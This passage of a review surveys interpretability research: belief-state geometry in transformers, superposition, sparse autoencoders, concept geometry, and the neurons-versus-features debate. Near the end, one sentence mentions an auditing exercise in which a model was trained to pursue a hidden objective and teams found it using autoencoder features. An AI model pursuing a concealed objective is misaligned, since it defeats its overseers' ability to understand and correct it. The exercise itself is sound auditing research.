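Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026), in *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, applied similar measures to lists people produced, such as the properties of a duck or all the animals they could name in a minute. For each item, the researchers passed the list up to that point to an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. If someone said "cat" and then "dog", the first point on the path was the vector for "cat" and the second was the vector for "cat dog".

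These paths describe human output in an embedding space. The model computes the coordinates, but the paths don't show how a language model processes text or how its hidden states develop.

In one of the four datasets, 76 Chilean participants listed properties of ten things. People with Parkinson's disease or a form of frontotemporal dementia took longer steps on average than healthy participants, and their points lay closer to the centre of their own path. In another dataset, steps between swear words were longer than steps between animals. List length could affect these comparisons. If a list's vector behaves roughly like an average of its items, the tenth item moves it much less than the second, so people who give shorter lists will have longer average steps regardless of what they list.

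### Predicting the path in advance

Most of these studies measure a path and then look for something it correlates with. In 2024, Shai and colleagues instead started from a theory that specifies where each new token should move the hidden state. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes whose rules they knew.

Suppose someone has two coins. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 20% of the time. After each toss, the person swaps coins with a probability of 10%. An observer who sees only the results can't know which coin is in use, but can calculate the probabilities. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, $b$. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process produces result $x$ and moves from coin $i$ to coin $j$, the best possible update is

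$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Starting from even odds, this gives:

| Results so far | Belief in coin 1 | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.54 |

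To predict the tosses as well as possible, a model has to distinguish these cases, including the order of the results. Belief states lie on a line when there are two coins, and in a triangle when there are three possible hidden conditions, with each corner representing certainty about one condition. Each new token maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states can form a fractal.

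Shai and colleagues calculated such a fractal in advance, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream to the belief states. Under this map, the hidden states reproduced the fractal. The map is unlikely to have created this pattern by itself, because it was fitted to far more sequences than it had dimensions.

In another of their processes, some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The transformer also represented these states differently, though the information was spread over several layers. It had therefore learned more than the next-token probabilities, even though it was trained only to predict the next token.

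Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so this test doesn't transfer directly to large models. In a 2026 study, *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and other colleagues tested a language model on text from a known process. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose average and spread the model could only infer from the list. The hidden states traced one curve as the average varied and another, roughly at right angles to the first, as the spread varied.

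When the distribution changed partway through a list, the hidden state moved from one region to the other. The model's predictions soon centred on the new average, but their spread took longer to match the new distribution. An observer who gave equal weight to every number would have adjusted much more slowly, because 100 new numbers after 1,000 old ones move the overall average only 9% of the way to the new one. The model therefore seems to give more weight to recent numbers.

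This team found the curves by averaging hidden states and, unlike Shai and colleagues, did not derive a shape beforehand. Adding the two curves' displacements, one for a new average and one for a new spread, predicted the hidden state well when the changes were small, but increasingly badly as both grew.

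## Neurons or learned features as the units of description, 2022 to 2026

A model's hidden states lie in a space of thousands of dimensions, which can be described with many different sets of axes. In the same way, a place on a map can be located by how far east and north it lies, or by how far northeast and northwest. Researchers would like axes that match the distinctions the model itself makes. The two candidates are the model's neurons and a set of directions that a second network learns from the hidden states.

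The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle, but those inside an MLP are not. An MLP multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of a *neuron*. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, training can favor aligning concepts with neurons.

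Yet many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. Perhaps a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, and makes room by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement they call *superposition*. To show that training can produce it, they built a tiny network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and tries to recover the list:

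$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$.

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. Place the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so that the dot product of any two is −0.5, and set $b$ to zero:

| Active features | Hidden state | Before ReLU | Output |
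|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. Two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel to zero. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average for the third, which has an error of $p(1-p)$. The two errors are equal at $p=1/3$. At $p=0.1$, superposition has an error of 0.0165 and the alternative 0.09.

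Without ReLU, the interference would add to the error even when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network of this kind never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Training produced arrangements of this kind. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, a network whose features were always active represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature adds to its neighbours' outputs, and ReLU does not remove this interference. A bias $b$ of −0.31 removes it but also lowers the output for a fully active feature from 1 to 0.69.

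Elhage and colleagues thought the polygons might be "too elegant to be true" outside the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trains similar networks on 1,000 features and reports that the amount of superposition depends on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, as well as on the data. It also finds that most features are either stored at nearly full length or hardly stored at all, and that frequent features are more likely to be stored.

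### Dictionaries of directions

If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong axes, and the right ones outnumber the dimensions. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used a *sparse autoencoder* to look for a better one in a small one-layer transformer. The autoencoder assigns each vector $x$ a long list $f$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$ plus a constant $b$. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, write the training objective as

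$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_0,\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b,$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of features in use. In the toy example, a hidden state of (−0.5, 0.87) takes two numbers to describe on the ordinary axes. A dictionary with the three directions needs one, the second feature at strength 1.

In early results, dictionary features tended to activate in more consistent contexts than neurons did. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) extended the method from the one-layer model to one of its large Claude models. But the vectors rebuilt from these features leave out some information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

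### Parallelograms and lobes

Li and colleagues studied how the learned directions in Gemma-2-2b are arranged relative to one another. They first searched for parallelograms like the one formed by king, queen, man and woman, and found mostly noise. To see why, they examined the model's hidden states in an early layer instead of the dictionary's directions, and found that the strongest component of the differences between words reflected word length.

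Such a distraction can hide a shared offset. Suppose the step from a country to its capital adds 5 on one axis, and a second axis records the number of letters. The offset from Austria to Vienna is then (5, −1), the offset from Switzerland to Bern is (5, −7), and the cosine between them is 0.73. Without the second axis, the offsets would be identical. Li and colleagues made the parallelograms much sharper by removing distractions of this kind with *linear discriminant analysis*, which keeps the directions along which groups differ a lot compared with the variation inside each group.

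That evidence comes from hidden states, so it only suggests what the autoencoder's features might contain. The method also requires pairs already known to share a relation, so a convincing test would use pairs it was not fitted to.

Their result about larger groups does concern learned features. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12, with 41 active on a typical token, and recorded which ones were active in the same 256-token stretches of 50,000 documents. They then grouped the features using only these records, not their directions, and the groups still occupied different regions of the space. One group was most active on code and mathematics. A split into three also separated short messages and dialogue from scientific papers. Agreement between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. This rules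 out chance but doesn't measure how sharply the regions divide.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the regions form. The toy model suggests one reason if we drop its assumption that features occur independently. Two features that always occur together can share a single dimension without error. If each is represented by the one-number vector 0.71 and both are 1, the hidden state is 1.41 and both outputs are 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. If only one is active, both outputs are 0.5, when they should be 1 and 0. Features that often occur together can therefore point the same way, while rare and independent ones work best at 90 degrees or more.

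Overlap between directions may also carry meaning. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in the middle layers of two Llama models. For each axis, they averaged the differences within ten pairs of opposites. They then projected 360 words onto the axes and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. The cosines between the axes also followed the correlations between people's ratings, so if people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the two axes point partly the same way. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance among the axes in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger, compared with 9% if all 32 were perpendicular.

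Kozlowski and Boutyline then pushed a word's hidden state along one axis and asked the model about another. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, could make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes, so the cosines predicted what the model wrote, even though training leaves some angles arbitrary. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. The axes are averages of hidden states, computed without an autoencoder, so the result bears on directions in general. It counts against assuming that one feature in an autoencoder's dictionary can be changed without affecting the others.

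### A curve in pieces

Autoencoders have a particular difficulty with rings and curves. Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 1. Four directions (up, down, left and right) can reconstruct every point exactly, but nearly every point needs two of them, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Twelve evenly spaced directions can approximate every point with one, for a penalty of $\lambda$ plus an average squared error of 0.023. The twelve therefore give a lower loss if $\lambda$ is larger than 0.023. With a hundred directions the error falls to about 0.0003, and the objective does not penalize dictionary size.

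So a bigger dictionary can cut the same circle into more pieces, and we can learn little about the model from their number. Someone reading the features one at a time would see a hundred narrow detectors and miss the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proposes recovering the curve itself from groups of features that vary together. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the dependence on dictionary size more favorably, as a "knob" for the resolution at which one views a model. That seems fair for a concept like "dog", which has breeds, but a smooth curve has no natural place to cut at any resolution.

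The approach can still work when a feature forms a ring. A 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that the approach depends on whether features add up and scale linearly, and that most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions.

### Back to the neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had abandoned neurons because of a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that interpretation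 requires.

Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If the networks relied on superposition, unrelated things would be expected to share neurons in the smaller versions.

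For language models the claim rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron there computes its activation from two readings of the hidden state,

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z).$$

The first factor is a gate that is close to zero when $g\cdot h$ is strongly negative. The second can be positive or negative, so Cammarata judges each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

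The percentage depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began in training as a detector of "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalization* and counts the result as one job with offshoots, but a reader who saw only the final list of triggers might count two. Cammarata concedes this dependence, adds that the percentage also varies with how many weak activations one includes, and advises against relying on it. I would also treat the comparison with 2023 as rough, since the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

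Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the same company and with Cammarata as a co-author, tried to make the claim measurable in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations by these circuits. Two texts that look unrelated fall in the same group if the neuron is part of the same circuit in both. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others.

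Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is lenient because random text rarely touches on the neuron's subject. In a stricter test, replacing the removed neuron with activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

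### What a neuron writes

Most earlier verdicts on neurons came from lists of the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the other end. An MLP adds

$$\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a vector that stays fixed after training. The text determines how much of $w_i$ the neuron adds, and with which sign, but never the vector itself.

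One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a vector in the middle of a model makes more likely later. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of the contrast with earlier conclusions is expected, because a neuron has a single output vector and so always writes along the same direction, apart from reversing its sign. That vector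 could still be a blend, such as the sum of a direction for "John" and one for "Tuesday", and a network that packed unrelated concepts into its neurons should have many blends. The low figure is evidence against that, but it depends on the lens, which can miss a component that has no word of its own.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This can be reconciled with the finding that concept directions turn by some 73 degrees between layers if later layers keep adding new vectors for the same concept. For example, adding (0, 3) to (1, 0) gives a total that is turned 72 degrees from the first vector, but the first vector is still part of the total and may still mean what it did.

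If the John neuron is active, we know what the model is about to favour, but not whether the text is about passwords or scripture. We might therefore expect neurons to be better for steering than for detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report roughly this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

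### How many neurons at once

Units that are easy to read can still be impractical if an explanation needs too many of them. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and they used the neurons to trace how a model reaches an output. This is useful support because it comes from outside Goodfire and Anthropic.

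The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. The question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
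| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons required falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the absolute number rises because the models grow faster than the share shrinks. Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Its 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert that is always on, and with that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Fully describing what a large model does on one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of single-function parts, many of them presumably doing related things. These results are not evidence that a neuron has several functions.

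### The case for learned features

One reason to keep learning features is that a good dictionary might combine many neurons that push in similar directions into one entry. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent related concepts.

A more basic reason is that the neuron results do not concern the residual stream, where most of the geometry in earlier sections was found. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons. All of them write to a stream of a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also distinguishes the stream from the neurons. She expects something like superposition in the stream,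 where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Both sides could then be right about different parts of the same network. Neurons would describe what each MLP adds to the stream, but a probe, a lens or a dictionary would still be needed to describe the accumulated state, which also includes the embedding and the attention outputs.

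Dictionaries have also had some practical success. Li and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other teams to identify it. One team quickly found it by looking at the autoencoder features active when the model behaved suspiciously.

It is still unclear how far the new findings about neurons extend. The 90% figure comes from one company's audits of one model, and the circuit descriptions come from a single model at the same company. The company also has supporting results for the 90% figure from other models, but it has not yet described them in detail. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether the techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures. Inneratom-ai found that much of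 the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which sorts tokens among the experts. Nobody has checked Goodfire's model for this, and its router depends much less on which token it receives. Inneratom-ai is now studying the 90% claim itself.
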